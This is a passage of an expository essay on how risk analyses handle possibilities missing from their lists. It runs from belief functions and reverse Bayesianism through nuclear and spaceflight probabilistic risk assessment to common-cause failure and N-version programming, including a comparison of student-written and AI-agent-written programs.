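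A witness says that the killer is a man, and the investigator considers the witness 0.7 reliable. She assigns a mass of 0.7 to "man" and the remaining 0.3 to "man or woman", because an unreliable witness tells her nothing about the killer's sex. Her belief in a statement is the total mass on sets of possibilities that guarantee it, and its plausibility is the total mass on sets compatible with it. "Man" therefore has belief 0.7 and plausibility 1, while "woman" has belief 0 and plausibility 0.3. An ordinary probability calculation that starts at fifty-fifty would give 0.85 for a man. Smets objects that the extra 0.15 would make sense only if someone had picked the killer at random from a half-male population.

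This represents ignorance about the listed answers well, but it doesn't yet allow for an answer that isn't listed. An investigator who has no evidence about which suspect is the killer assigns a mass of 1 to the whole list of suspects, so she is still certain that the killer is on it.

Smets changed what happens when evidence rules suspects out. Suppose the only men on the list are Phil and Tom. If Phil has an alibi, the 0.7 moves to Tom, and such transfers give Smets's model its name. If Tom also has an alibi, no men are left on the list. Shafer's version allows no mass on the empty set, the group with no members, so the investigator has to discard the 0.7 and scale the remaining 0.3 up to 1, a step called normalising. She is then certain that one of the women on the list did it, although the only witness said it was a man. Smets lets the 0.7 stay on the empty set, where it can represent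 the possibility that the culprit is not on the list.

### Zadeh's two doctors

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised a famous example of how badly normalising can go wrong. Two doctors examine a patient who has exactly one disease. The first assigns a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The second assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Dempster's rule for combining independent sources multiplies their masses and assigns each product to whatever the two opinions have in common.

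| | Concussion (0.99) | Tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| **Meningitis (0.99)** | nothing in common: 0.9801 | nothing in common: 0.0099 |
| **Tumour (0.01)** | nothing in common: 0.0099 | tumour: 0.0001 |

The three cells where the two diagnoses differ add up to 0.9999. If we throw this away and normalise, the tumour gets 0.0001/0.0001 = 1. Combining the doctors' opinions has made the tumour certain, although both thought it very unlikely.

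The calculation has a reasonable defence, since the first doctor gave concussion a mass of exactly zero and the second did the same for meningitis. If both are right to rule those out and the list is complete, only the tumour remains. The result depends heavily on the zeros. If each doctor lowers their favourite to 0.98 and gives 0.01 to the other's, the tumour falls to about 0.005 after normalising. So one could blame the doctors for ruling out a disease they had only found unlikely.

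Without normalising, 0.9999 of the mass stays on the empty set. On the open-world reading, this is a sign that the list may be wrong and the patient may have a disease that neither doctor considered. Smets's rival reading is that the sources conflict, perhaps because one is unreliable. For example, one doctor may have misread a scan or looked at another patient's chart.

On this second reading, the usual remedy is to trust the doctors less before combining their opinions. If we consider each doctor 90% reliable, we move a tenth of each one's mass to "any of the three diseases". Combining and normalising then gives meningitis and concussion about 0.47 each and the tumour about 0.01, with the rest undecided among the three. This looks much more sensible, but it still assumes that the answer is on the list. If the patient has an unlisted infection, the method lowers confidence in the wrong diagnoses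 but assigns no mass to the infection.

The 0.9999 doesn't show which reading is right. As a warning that possibilities are missing, the mass on the empty set can also give false alarms and miss real gaps. Two doctors who each give meningitis 0.5 and concussion 0.5 agree perfectly, yet the rule puts 0.5 on the empty set. Two doctors who both give meningitis 0.99 and the tumour 0.01 put only about 0.02 there, even if the patient has a disease that neither has heard of. A possibility missing from both lists doesn't raise the number, and people who trained on the same textbook may well have the same gap in their lists.

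Engineers face the same problem when they combine reports from several sensors. In *A Protocol for Selecting a Rule of Combination*, El-Mahassni considers sensors that identify cyber attacks by comparing them with a library of known attacks. If engineers treat an incomplete library as complete, the combined reports may identify a new attack as a known one. Keeping the conflict between reports visible gives an operator a reason to check. But the operator has to notice the conflict before making a decision, because Smets converts masses into ordinary probabilities at that point. In Zadeh's example, only the tumour has any mass left to convert, so the conversion would make the tumour falsely appear certain again.

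### Savage's small worlds

Savage also kept a list complete without a catch-all by making its entries broad, like "runs" and "stops" for the pump. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he describes a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide whether to break a sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away. The list has two entries, "good" and "rotten." Savage calls this simplified problem a small world. Each entry stands for a vast number of situations in a "grand world" that would distinguish everything relevant to the cook. "Good," for example, covers both the cases in which the gas is on and those in which it is off.

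Nothing can fall outside this list, but Savage's cook can still overlook something that affects what follows from an entry. The cook expects a six-egg omelette from breaking a good egg into the bowl, and won't get one if the gas is off. Similarly, a plant owner might expect the spare pump to take over if the main pump stops, but it can't if both draw from the same pond and a sheet of plastic covers both intakes. The owner's list of possibilities is complete, but it doesn't separate stoppages the spare can deal with from those it can't.

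Savage thought such simplifications were unavoidable, since nobody can plan even a picnic by considering everything that might happen. He admitted that he couldn't fully explain how people arrive at a small world or justify it. Under his approach, an engineer with a coarse list should question the consequences attached to each entry, but she has no test of whether she has drawn enough distinctions.

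### Making room for a discovery

Ordinary Bayesian updating can only rule out possibilities or shift probability among those already listed. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) ask what should happen when the list grows. They build the list from the actions people know of and the consequences they can imagine. Each entry specifies what every action would lead to, so two actions and two consequences give four entries. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. Discovering a third action instead raises it to eight, because each old entry splits in two.

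People can also discover a new link between an action and a consequence when they already knew about both. Karni and Vierø's example comes from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal. Doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and about yellow fever, but assigned no probability to the bowls causing the disease.

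Karni and Vierø start from conditions on rational choice, mainly that a discovery should not change how people rank options that differ only in their results under the old possibilities. They prove that the probabilities of the old possibilities must then keep their ratios. Suppose an engineer using the closed pump model attributes a stoppage to the seal with probability 0.5, the bearing with 0.25 and the motor with 0.25. She then learns that plastic bags can block the intake. If she gives a blocked intake 0.2, the other three shrink to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. If she gives it 0.6, they shrink to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The seal remains twice as likely as the bearing in both cases.

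With a catch-all, a new entry takes its probability from a reserve for unlisted possibilities, and the probabilities of the old entries stay the same. The philosopher John Earman worried that a fixed reserve would shrink with each discovery, so later discoveries would start with very little probability. Karni and Vierø's rule avoids this by reducing the probability of every old entry by the same proportion.

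The rule is sensible when a discovery is unrelated to the old entries, but often it is related. Suppose the engineer learns that a blocked intake makes the motor overheat, and that this explains half the stoppages she recorded under "motor burns out". She should then move 0.125 from the motor to the blocked intake and leave the seal at 0.5. The seal goes from twice as likely as the motor to four times as likely. Karni and Vierø could reply that she has learned two things, a new possibility and a fact about her records, and that ordinary updating handles the second. That is fair, but in practice the same accident report tends to contain both.

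The rule also doesn't determine whether she should give the blocked intake a probability of 0.2 or 0.6. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply its starting probabilities either. This is correct about the theory, but it is little help to an engineer who has years of records on seals and none on plastic bags. She also can't use the rule to calculate anything until someone mentions plastic bags.

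In a sequel, Karni and Vierø (2014) consider people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. Their choices reveal how likely they think a discovery is and what value they attach to consequences that they can't describe and that may not exist. An engineer who pays for a thicker casing against a threat she can't name is acting on such a belief. But a number inferred from her choices measures how wary she is, and a complacent engineer with the same pump would give a lower one. To learn how much her list leaves out, she needs data on how often unlisted things happen. Good-Turing estimation, for example, uses the number of kinds of event seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind.

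## Completeness in probabilistic risk assessment

In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts list accident scenarios, estimate the probability of each, and add up the results to get the total risk, which leaves out any scenario they missed. Nuclear plants and spacecraft have long enough histories for us to compare these lists with the accidents that followed.

### Working forwards and backwards from a failure

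A large plant has too many possible sequences of events to list. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) suggests that a real system might have billions, and describes the standard methods of analysis as different ways of selecting a part small enough to analyze.

In a failure mode and effects analysis, an engineer lists how each component can fail and what would follow. An event tree starts from one failure and works forward in time, branching wherever a safety system may work or fail. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backward to its causes, which the engineer joins with "and" and "or" gates. The event above an "and" gate happens only if all the causes below it happen, while the event above an "or" gate happens if at least one of them does.

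Suppose our cooling-water pump serves a chemical reactor. If the pump stops, a spare should start, and if the spare fails, an automatic system should shut the reactor down. The engineer first needs the probability that the spare fails when called on. Her fault tree has an "or" gate at the top, because the spare may jam (0.02) or have no electricity. Under "no electricity" she puts an "and" gate, because the mains (0.01) and the backup generator (0.1) must both fail. If those two failures are independent, she can multiply them to get 0.001. At the "or" gate she adds the two causes and subtracts their overlap:

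$$0.02 + 0.001 - 0.02 \times 0.001 \approx 0.021$$

She enters this in her event tree, along with the closed model's 0.04 a year for the main pump and 0.01 for shutdown system failure. Like the other pump figures, these are invented.

| What happens in a year | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Main pump keeps running | 1 − 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Main pump stops, spare starts | 0.04 × 0.979 | 0.03916 |
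| Both pumps fail, shutdown works | 0.04 × 0.021 × 0.99 | 0.00083 |
| Both pumps and the shutdown fail | 0.04 × 0.021 × 0.01 | 0.0000084 |

The last row is the accident, with a probability of about 1 in 120,000 a year. The four rows add up to 1, and the tree is complete in the sense that the pump either stops or doesn't. The engineer makes the closed-world assumption lower down, at the "or" gates, by using 0.04 and 0.021 as totals, although the first covers only the seal, the bearing and the motor, and the second covers only two causes of failure in the spare.

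The analyst also makes this assumption at the start, when she chooses which events to start a tree from. She has no tree for an operator who puts the wrong chemical into the reactor and overheats it while the main pump runs normally.

An omitted cause can add substantially to the probability of an accident even if it is rare. For example, a plastic sheet might cover the intakes of both pumps once in 1,000 years. The listed causes stop the main pump forty times as often, but the sheet disables both pumps at once, which is a common-cause failure. It therefore adds 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 to the probability of the accident, more than doubling it.

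### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers wanted to know the probability of a disaster long before they could calculate it. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes a 1953 attempt at Hanford, the plutonium works that General Electric ran for the US government. The company's statistics director there proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the probability of each one, and combining the results. Eight months later the company realised that it couldn't get realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining all the possible paths to failure, and its statisticians and engineers didn't know each other's fields.

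Regulators had already tried a rule that needed no list of failures. A committee under the physicist Edward Teller proposed an empty zone around each reactor, whose size in miles was 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts, or 5 miles for a 250-megawatt reactor. Distance offers some protection whatever goes wrong, and the committee defended the rule by citing its own ignorance. But the zones around Hanford's reactors extended beyond the site's borders, even though the site was huge, and the rule soon became unworkable.

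Designers of civilian plants worked instead from a list of "credible" events, such as the loss of outside power, and ignored others, such as a meteor strike. That list was closed too, though its events had no assigned probabilities.

Fault trees came to the nuclear industry from aerospace, where engineers had used them on the Minuteman missile. In 1972 the US government commissioned a full assessment under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It involved about 60 people, took three years and cost about four million dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team put the probability of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They estimated a probability for each core-melt accident they had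 identified and then combined the estimates, as the engineer did at her "or" gates.

In their summary, the team raised the question of how anyone could know that they had included all accidents. They answered that they had drawn on more than twenty years of experience, analysed many failures for the first time, and screened thousands of possible accident paths. They admitted that they couldn't prove the list complete, but thought it unlikely that they had overlooked an accident that would significantly change the overall risk.

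Their best argument was that a large release of radioactivity requires molten fuel, and fuel melts only if the cooling fails or the reactor produces more heat than the cooling can remove. This list is coarse, like "runs" and "stops" for the pump, and we know from physics that it is complete without having to imagine every cause. There is therefore good reason to think that every serious accident will pass through some branch of the tree. But the figure of 1 in 20,000 also depends on knowing the ways to reach each branch, and the team had to rely on experience and imagination to identify them.

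### The Lewis review

In 1977, after a long controversy over the study, the NRC appointed seven reviewers under H. W. Lewis, including past critics and defenders. They judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. But they couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, and they were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the figure's uncertainty. The team had raised the figure by giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, and had probably lowered it by treating common-cause failures too lightly.

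The reviewers wrote that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense". Since this is true of every such analysis, they argued that what matters is whether analysts can show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions to the risk. They called an omission significant if it would change the overall risk by a factor of two or more. This standard is more helpful than mathematical completeness because evidence can bear on whether an analysis meets it.

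The reviewers disagreed about what the evidence showed. In the three years since the study, nobody had found a new accident sequence that doubled or tripled the risk. American reactors had also run for several hundred reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), long enough for warning signs of unlisted accidents to appear. The reviewers knew of no such signs, except possibly the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Some concluded that unlisted sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor but not by ten. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could analyse such a complex system well enough to be confident that its risk was far below the limit set by experience.

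Von Hippel had a point, because operating experience set only a very loose upper limit on the rate of core melts. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without one. If the true rate had been 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year, ten times the prediction, there would still have been an 86% chance of seeing no core melts in that time. The optimists therefore had to rely mostly on the absence of warning signs, which is reassuring only if people would recognise such signs.

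Six months after the review, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) attribute the accident mainly to inadequate diagnostic equipment in the control room. The accident followed a branch that was already on the Rasmussen team's tree, in which emergency cooling water fails to reach a core. The team had estimated the probability of that failure without including inadequate diagnostic equipment as a cause.

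### What plant owners must do about omissions

*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) sets out how the NRC now treats the problem. It is for plant owners who use a PRA to support a request, such as one to change equipment or operating rules, and for the officials who review the request. It divides completeness uncertainty into omissions that analysts know about and those they don't.

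Known omissions are common. A plant's PRA may leave out earthquakes, or it may cover only accidents at full power and not those during shutdown. Analysts often leave out ageing and poor organisation because experts don't agree on how to model them.

The owner has to show that a known omission doesn't matter to the decision. Sometimes one sentence is enough, such as a statement that an avalanche can't hit a plant in the middle of a desert. Otherwise the owner can calculate an upper bound on the risk, for example by assuming that any fire in a room destroys everything in it and that nobody puts it out. If the risk is negligible even then, the owner can leave fires in that room out of the PRA. If it isn't, the owner can try a more realistic calculation, extend the PRA, or change the request so that the omission no longer affects it. An owner may not leave out a hazard merely because the plant's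 design accounts for it, since a full calculation might still show a noticeable risk.

None of this works for an omission that nobody knows about. Even the worst case in these calculations must be "credible", meaning that relevant experts can believe in it and it has a sound technical basis. Drouin and colleagues leave unknown omissions to other methods, such as safety margins. The NRC's reviewers also look for monitoring that would reveal deteriorating performance early. They ask for less justification when the estimated risk is about a tenth of the guideline than when it is close to the guideline. A gap of that size leaves room for a fairly large omission.

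The guidance has its own list of hazards, including aircraft impacts, wildfires, tsunamis, meteoroids and space weather. One entry covers mussels, fish and vegetation that build up on a water intake, a hazard similar to the plastic bag. According to a note under the list, there may be other hazards, and analysts must examine the plant and its surroundings to find them.

### A branch for unknown causes

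In the NASA-sponsored paper *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Everett and Dezfuli (2018) try to quantify the unknown omissions too. They add an input, "unknown causes", to the "or" gate above a system's known causes. The previous section showed how hard it is to say what evidence a catch-all like this predicts. Everett and Dezfuli avoid that difficulty by calculating its probability from the system's total probability of failure.

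Let *K* be the probability that the system fails from a known cause, *U* the probability that it fails from an unknown one, and *T* the total. The system survives only if it escapes both kinds of cause. If the two are independent, the probabilities of escaping them multiply:

$$1 - T = (1 - K)(1 - U)$$

Solving for *U* gives

$$U = \frac{T - K}{1 - K}$$

With 0.1 for the known causes and 0.3 for the total, *U* is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. This is more than the difference of 0.2 because a system can fail from both kinds of cause at once, and those cases are already part of the 0.1.

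The engineer needs to know *T* before she can use the formula, and she cannot get it from a tree. Everett and Dezfuli estimate it from experience with similar systems. Launch vehicles have never done much better than 1 failure in 200 launches, so Everett and Dezfuli would not believe that a new rocket fails less than once in 500. They answer the objection that engineers may have no such belief by arguing that someone with no idea of *T* would have no grounds for suspecting unknown causes either. They add that most new systems develop out of old ones, and that an ordinary PRA ignores this experience.

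This is a good reply for rockets, but it is weaker when no closely similar systems exist, because engineers may then reasonably suspect that they have missed something without knowing how much. The formula also can't improve an engineer's estimate of the total, since it only splits up the total she supplies. The split can still be useful if she makes it separately for each part of the system, because it then shows where the unknown causes are likely to be and where more testing would help. But she needs a believable total for every part. Everett and Dezfuli anticipate the objection that this requires too much extra data. They answer that an ordinary PRA needs the same data and fills the gap with the most optimistic assumption possible, that the list is complete. They would rather begin with a vague estimate and improve it with expert opinion and the histories of similar systems.

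Everett and Dezfuli argue that known and unknown causes of failure can be treated as independent because engineers have already investigated the known causes and understand their implications, so whatever remains unknown is probably unrelated to them. Even if that is wrong, the estimate of *U*, the probability of failure from unknown causes, can't change much. With a total failure probability of 0.3 and a known part of 0.1, *U* is 0.22 if the two kinds of cause are independent, 0.2 if they never occur together, and 0.3 if every failure from a known cause comes with an unknown one. Wrongly assuming independence is more dangerous at "and" gates, where failure requires every input to fail. If two backup systems each have a 0.22 chance of failing from unknown causes, both will fail about 5% of the time if those causes are independent, but 22% of the time if they are the same cause.

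The engineer's uncertainties about *K* and *U* may be correlated. A badly managed factory will probably have more failures of every kind, so if *K* turns out higher than expected, *U* may well be higher too. Everett and Dezfuli assume that these uncertainties are perfectly correlated and run a simulation with 10,000 trials. They use distributions with an average of 0.1 for *K* and 0.3 for *T*, and get an average of 0.23 for *U*, close to the 0.22 given by the simple formula.

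They also let the PRA influence the estimate of total risk. If analysts usually identify about 30% of a system's risk, as in their example, a known risk of 0.1 suggests a total of about 0.33. The hard part is finding out what share analysts usually identify.

### The record of rockets and reactors

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett used sixty years of accidents to compare the total risk early in a system's life with the part that analysts knew about and rated correctly. They divided the total by the known part, so a result of 1 means that analysts missed nothing important.

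| System | Total risk divided by known risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle, before flight 25 | about 5 | One risk model, with and without the lessons of two accidents |
| Molniya/Soyuz rockets | about 10 | Launch failures |
| Atlas rocket | about 3 | Launch failures |
| Delta rocket | about 1 | Launch failures |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 | Core melts against the 1975 prediction |

Teri Hamlin and colleagues applied NASA's late, detailed Shuttle risk model, which drew on what NASA had learned from the losses of *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, to earlier flights. Hamlin's team retrospectively put the risk of losing the crew on the first flight at 1 in 12. Earlier predictions of the risk were much lower. One analysis gave between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and limited assessments gave 1 in 131 and 1 in 234. Weatherwax, an early analyst, came much closer with 1 in 35.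 These figures do not all describe the same Shuttle, because NASA kept changing the design.

Benjamin estimated what a good PRA would have shown at the time by replacing the risks that the two accidents had revealed with present-day values in the retrospective model, as if neither accident had happened. The risk in the original model was about five times that in the modified one just before flight 25, *Challenger*'s last, and still about three times as high before flight 87. The factor of five therefore compares two versions of a modern model, and nobody produced the lower figure in 1986.

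The retrospective risk estimate of 1 in 12 may also be somewhat too high. If the risk were constant at that level, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be only about 1 in 8, though the crews may have been lucky.

The risk did not always fall with experience. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the Shuttle's external fuel tank, more debris began to hit the orbiter, and the total risk rose by about 80%, according to the retrospective estimate. No one had expected this. Changing a machine can make a nearly complete list of its risks less complete.

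For the rockets, Benjamin and colleagues had many more failures to work with, 390 in 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999. Early Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which Soviet engineers built in a great hurry, failed about ten times as often as known risks would explain. In the programmes the team studied, the risk from all causes halved about every 40 flights because engineers removed each cause after they discovered it. Delta initially failed about as often as known risks would explain, because its engineers had replaced the parts that proved unreliable in its predecessor, Thor, which failed in 5 of its 10 launches in its first year.

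These ratios come from how failure rates fell over time, not from any list the rockets' engineers wrote. If a team knew a valve was bad and launched anyway, the failure would look the same in the data as a complete surprise.

The reactor figure is based on three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years. That is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the rate predicted in 1975. Benjamin and colleagues get ten times the predicted rate by counting only the first 4,000 reactor-years, which include two of the three accidents. But ending the count soon after an accident makes the rate look high.

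Three accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The usual 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700. If the prediction of 1 in 20,000 was right, we'd expect 0.75 accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more would be about 4%, so the prediction looks too low but isn't ruled out. Rasmussen's team allowed for an error of about a factor of 5 in either direction in its accident probabilities, and the observed rate of 1 in 5,000 is within that range.

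The result also depends on how accidents are counted. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, and since the prediction was per reactor, one could count five melts instead of three accidents. The rate would then be 1 in 3,000, nearly seven times the prediction. But a single tsunami caused all three melts, so they are much weaker evidence than three separate accidents would be. Rasmussen's team also studied only the types of reactor then in use in the United States, and Chernobyl's was a Soviet design. Excluding Chernobyl while keeping roughly the same number of reactor-years brings the ratio below 3. The reactor record seems to support a ratio somewhere between 2 and 10, and a narrower range would be hard to defend.

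Benjamin and colleagues use the record to recommend how much margin to add to the known risk. For a careful programme with familiar technology, they recommend a margin about equal to the known risk. For new technology under heavy time pressure, they recommend four times the known risk, and in extreme cases up to nine times. After 125 flights with a steady failure rate, they recommend no margin. It is plausible that the margin should grow with novelty and time pressure and shrink with flight experience, but each figure rests largely on one vehicle. The upper limit of nine, for instance, comes directly from the experience with Molniya and Soyuz.

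### O-rings, foam and a tsunami

The title of Benjamin and colleagues' paper pairs "unknown" risks with "underappreciated" ones, which people knew about but underestimated. The record counts both kinds together, which affects the Shuttle most because its factor of 5 comes mainly from *Challenger* and *Columbia*.

*Challenger* broke up after hot gas escaped past O-rings, the rubber seals in a joint of one of its booster rockets, and reached the fuel tank. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against launching because they were worried about the seals in such cold weather, but managers decided to launch. Because the hazard had already been identified, a more complete list of hazards would not have saved the crew.

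In *Columbia*'s case, a piece of foam from the fuel tank broke a panel on the front edge of the wing, and hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry. Foam had been hitting orbiters for years, so foam strikes were a known problem, though foam breaking a wing panel may not have been. As with flight 243, whether the danger was known depends on how specifically it is described. Benjamin and colleagues call both Shuttle accidents underappreciated, which seems right. The factor of 5 therefore mostly measures how far people discounted dangers they had seen, and is weak evidence of how many dangers were missing from their lists.

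At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded the plant and cut off the electricity needed to cool the reactors. The plant's designers had allowed for a tsunami, but with a much lower wave. Benjamin and colleagues class this as a known risk. In a footnote they concede that others would call it underappreciated, but argue that one such accident can't show whether the estimate was too low or the plant was unlucky. That is true if the accident count is the only evidence, but one can also check an estimate of wave heights against traces of earlier tsunamis.

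Three Mile Island and Chernobyl are better examples of gaps in an analysis. Rasmussen's calculation left out the inadequate instruments at Three Mile Island, and operators at Chernobyl took harmful actions of a kind that risk analysts did not yet model. Benjamin and colleagues class the risks behind both accidents as unknown or underappreciated. Excluding them leaves one accident from known risks in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the predicted 1 in 20,000. On this reading, Rasmussen's estimate was about right for the risks it covered but too low overall because it omitted others. I wouldn't put much weight on the agreement, since it depends on a single accident and on classing Fukushima as a known risk.

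Someone deciding only whether the total risk of a launch is acceptable can pool the two kinds of risk, because the crew is in the same danger either way. But an engineer who wants to reduce the risk has to separate them, and the formula for unknown causes doesn't do that. In the earlier example, she rated the known causes at 0.1 and the total risk was 0.3. If the known causes really amount to 0.2, the true figure for unknown causes is 0.1/0.8, or 0.125, but the formula still gives 0.22. If she believes it, she will search for new causes while half of the missing risk comes from known causes she rated too low.

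## Protection against failures that nobody listed

Many causes of failure have the same effect, so an engineer can often protect a machine without knowing them all. A worn bearing, a burnt-out motor and a plastic bag in the intake all stop the flow of cooling water. A tank of reserve water on the roof helps in each case, even if the engineer never thought of plastic bags. She still has to assume that an unforeseen failure will appear as a loss of flow, and that its cause won't also empty the tank.

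### Margins

Suppose a pipe normally carries water at 10 bar and bursts above 30 bar. Its safety margin is the difference between the two pressures, 20 bar, and its safety factor is their ratio, 3. The pipe will survive a surge to 25 bar whether the surge comes from a stuck valve, a careless operator or something nobody considered.

This protection works only against causes that act through pressure, and only while the pipe keeps its strength. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a tank in which moisture corrodes the metal until ordinary operating pressure can burst it. A thicker wall delays the rupture, but corrosion uses up the margin without a rise in pressure to warn the operators. Boeing's 40-inch crack allowance failed on flight 243 for a related reason, because it allowed only for a single growing crack.

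### Two pumps and a common cause

Redundancy means having more components than the job requires. A spare pump can restore the flow no matter what stopped the main pump, as long as the same cause doesn't also stop the spare.

Suppose each pump fails once in 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion when the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or once in a million demands. Now suppose that 10% of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both. Engineers call this share the beta factor, β. If *p* is the failure probability of one pump, then

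$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2 = 0.0001 + 0.0009^2 \approx 0.0001$$

Both pumps now fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times the rate calculated by assuming independent failures. Nearly all of these joint failures come from the common cause. A third identical pump would hardly help if the common cause disables all three, though assuming independence would give a rate of one failure in a billion demands.

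Independence is a closed-world assumption. An engineer who multiplies 0.001 by 0.001 to get the probability that two pumps both fail assumes that no cause links the failures, including causes she hasn't thought of. She can add the links she knows about to her fault tree, such as a shared electricity supply, but when she multiplies, she still assumes that her list of links is complete.

The beta factor allows for common-cause failures that a risk model doesn't list individually. The NRC's *Issues Important to Quantification of Risk* explains that analysts used it where records didn't reveal the mechanism of a common-cause failure, or where there were too many rare mechanisms to model separately. This catch-all is based on data, because people can count how often similar pumps fail together without knowing why.

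The data are thin, however. The NRC analysts' estimates for different kinds of pump ranged from 0.026 to 0.21. Over that range, the rate at which both of our pumps fail would go from once in about 37,000 demands to once in about 4,700. The lowest estimate, for pumps that supply cooling water, came from only two common-cause failures and ten cases in which a pump was degraded but could still run. The analysts gave each degraded pump a tenth of the weight of a failed one. Counting the degraded pumps as failures would nearly triple the estimate. For air-operated valves, the analysts relied on the judgement of project staff, who settled on 0.1.

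When the analysts set every beta factor to zero, the estimated frequency of core damage fell by 10 to 26% at the four plants they checked. This effect is far smaller than the hundredfold difference in the pump example, partly because the fault trees still contained the shared causes the analysts could name. A beta factor also covers only similar components, so it doesn't account for a flood that disables the pumps and the reactor's shutdown system together.

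### Twenty-seven programs for one missile system

Identical pumps tend to wear out in the same way, so engineers sometimes use diverse equipment, such as an electric pump that draws from a pond and a diesel pump that draws from a well. Diversity matters even more in software, where a spare copy of a program gives no protection against a programming error because it contains the same error and fails on the same inputs. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer.

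Predictions that this method would be very reliable assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program got a different set so that the entry test wouldn't filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random cases and compared their answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

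Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 cases, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Some of the shared mistakes were omitted cases. The programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot 180. Students working alone at different universities had missed the same kinds of cases, and Knight and Leveson didn't think that any of the shared faults came from an unclear specification.

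Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students rejected the experiment. They said that the students who wrote the programs had worked casually, that 200 test cases were too few, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' studies with published failure rates. In their latest study, the critics had counted identical faults but had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. A NASA project that included one of the critics tested this with 20 programs and also found that they did not fail independently.

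Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument, though their claim was narrow. They tested N-version programming on one small problem and said explicitly that their result did not show it to be useless. Their programs failed on average 700 times per million cases, while groups of three that voted failed about 40 times per million, so voting reduced failures about 17-fold. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about one failure per million for a group of three. Assuming independence would therefore have made voting look some 40 times safer than it was.

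The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. One critic argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of versions make similar errors, since otherwise the versions disagree and the system gives no answer. Knight and Leveson replied that by this standard, a program that always aborts is perfectly reliable. Who is right depends on what happens when the system gives no answer. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed, which is safe for trains. But an anti-missile system that gives no answer lets the missile through.

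In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the entry test.

| | Students, 1986 | AI coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Shared failures expected if independent | about 127 | about 115 |
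| Shared failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures per million, one program | about 700 | about 387 |
| Average failures per million, three voting | about 40 | about 131 |

More of the agents' programs were flawless, but voting helped them less. It cut their failures about threefold, and even that figure overstates the benefit, because one very poor program accounts for more than half of the average of 387. Without that program, the average would be about 173. Many of the other faulty programs failed on exactly the same inputs, even when different companies' models had written them in different languages. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

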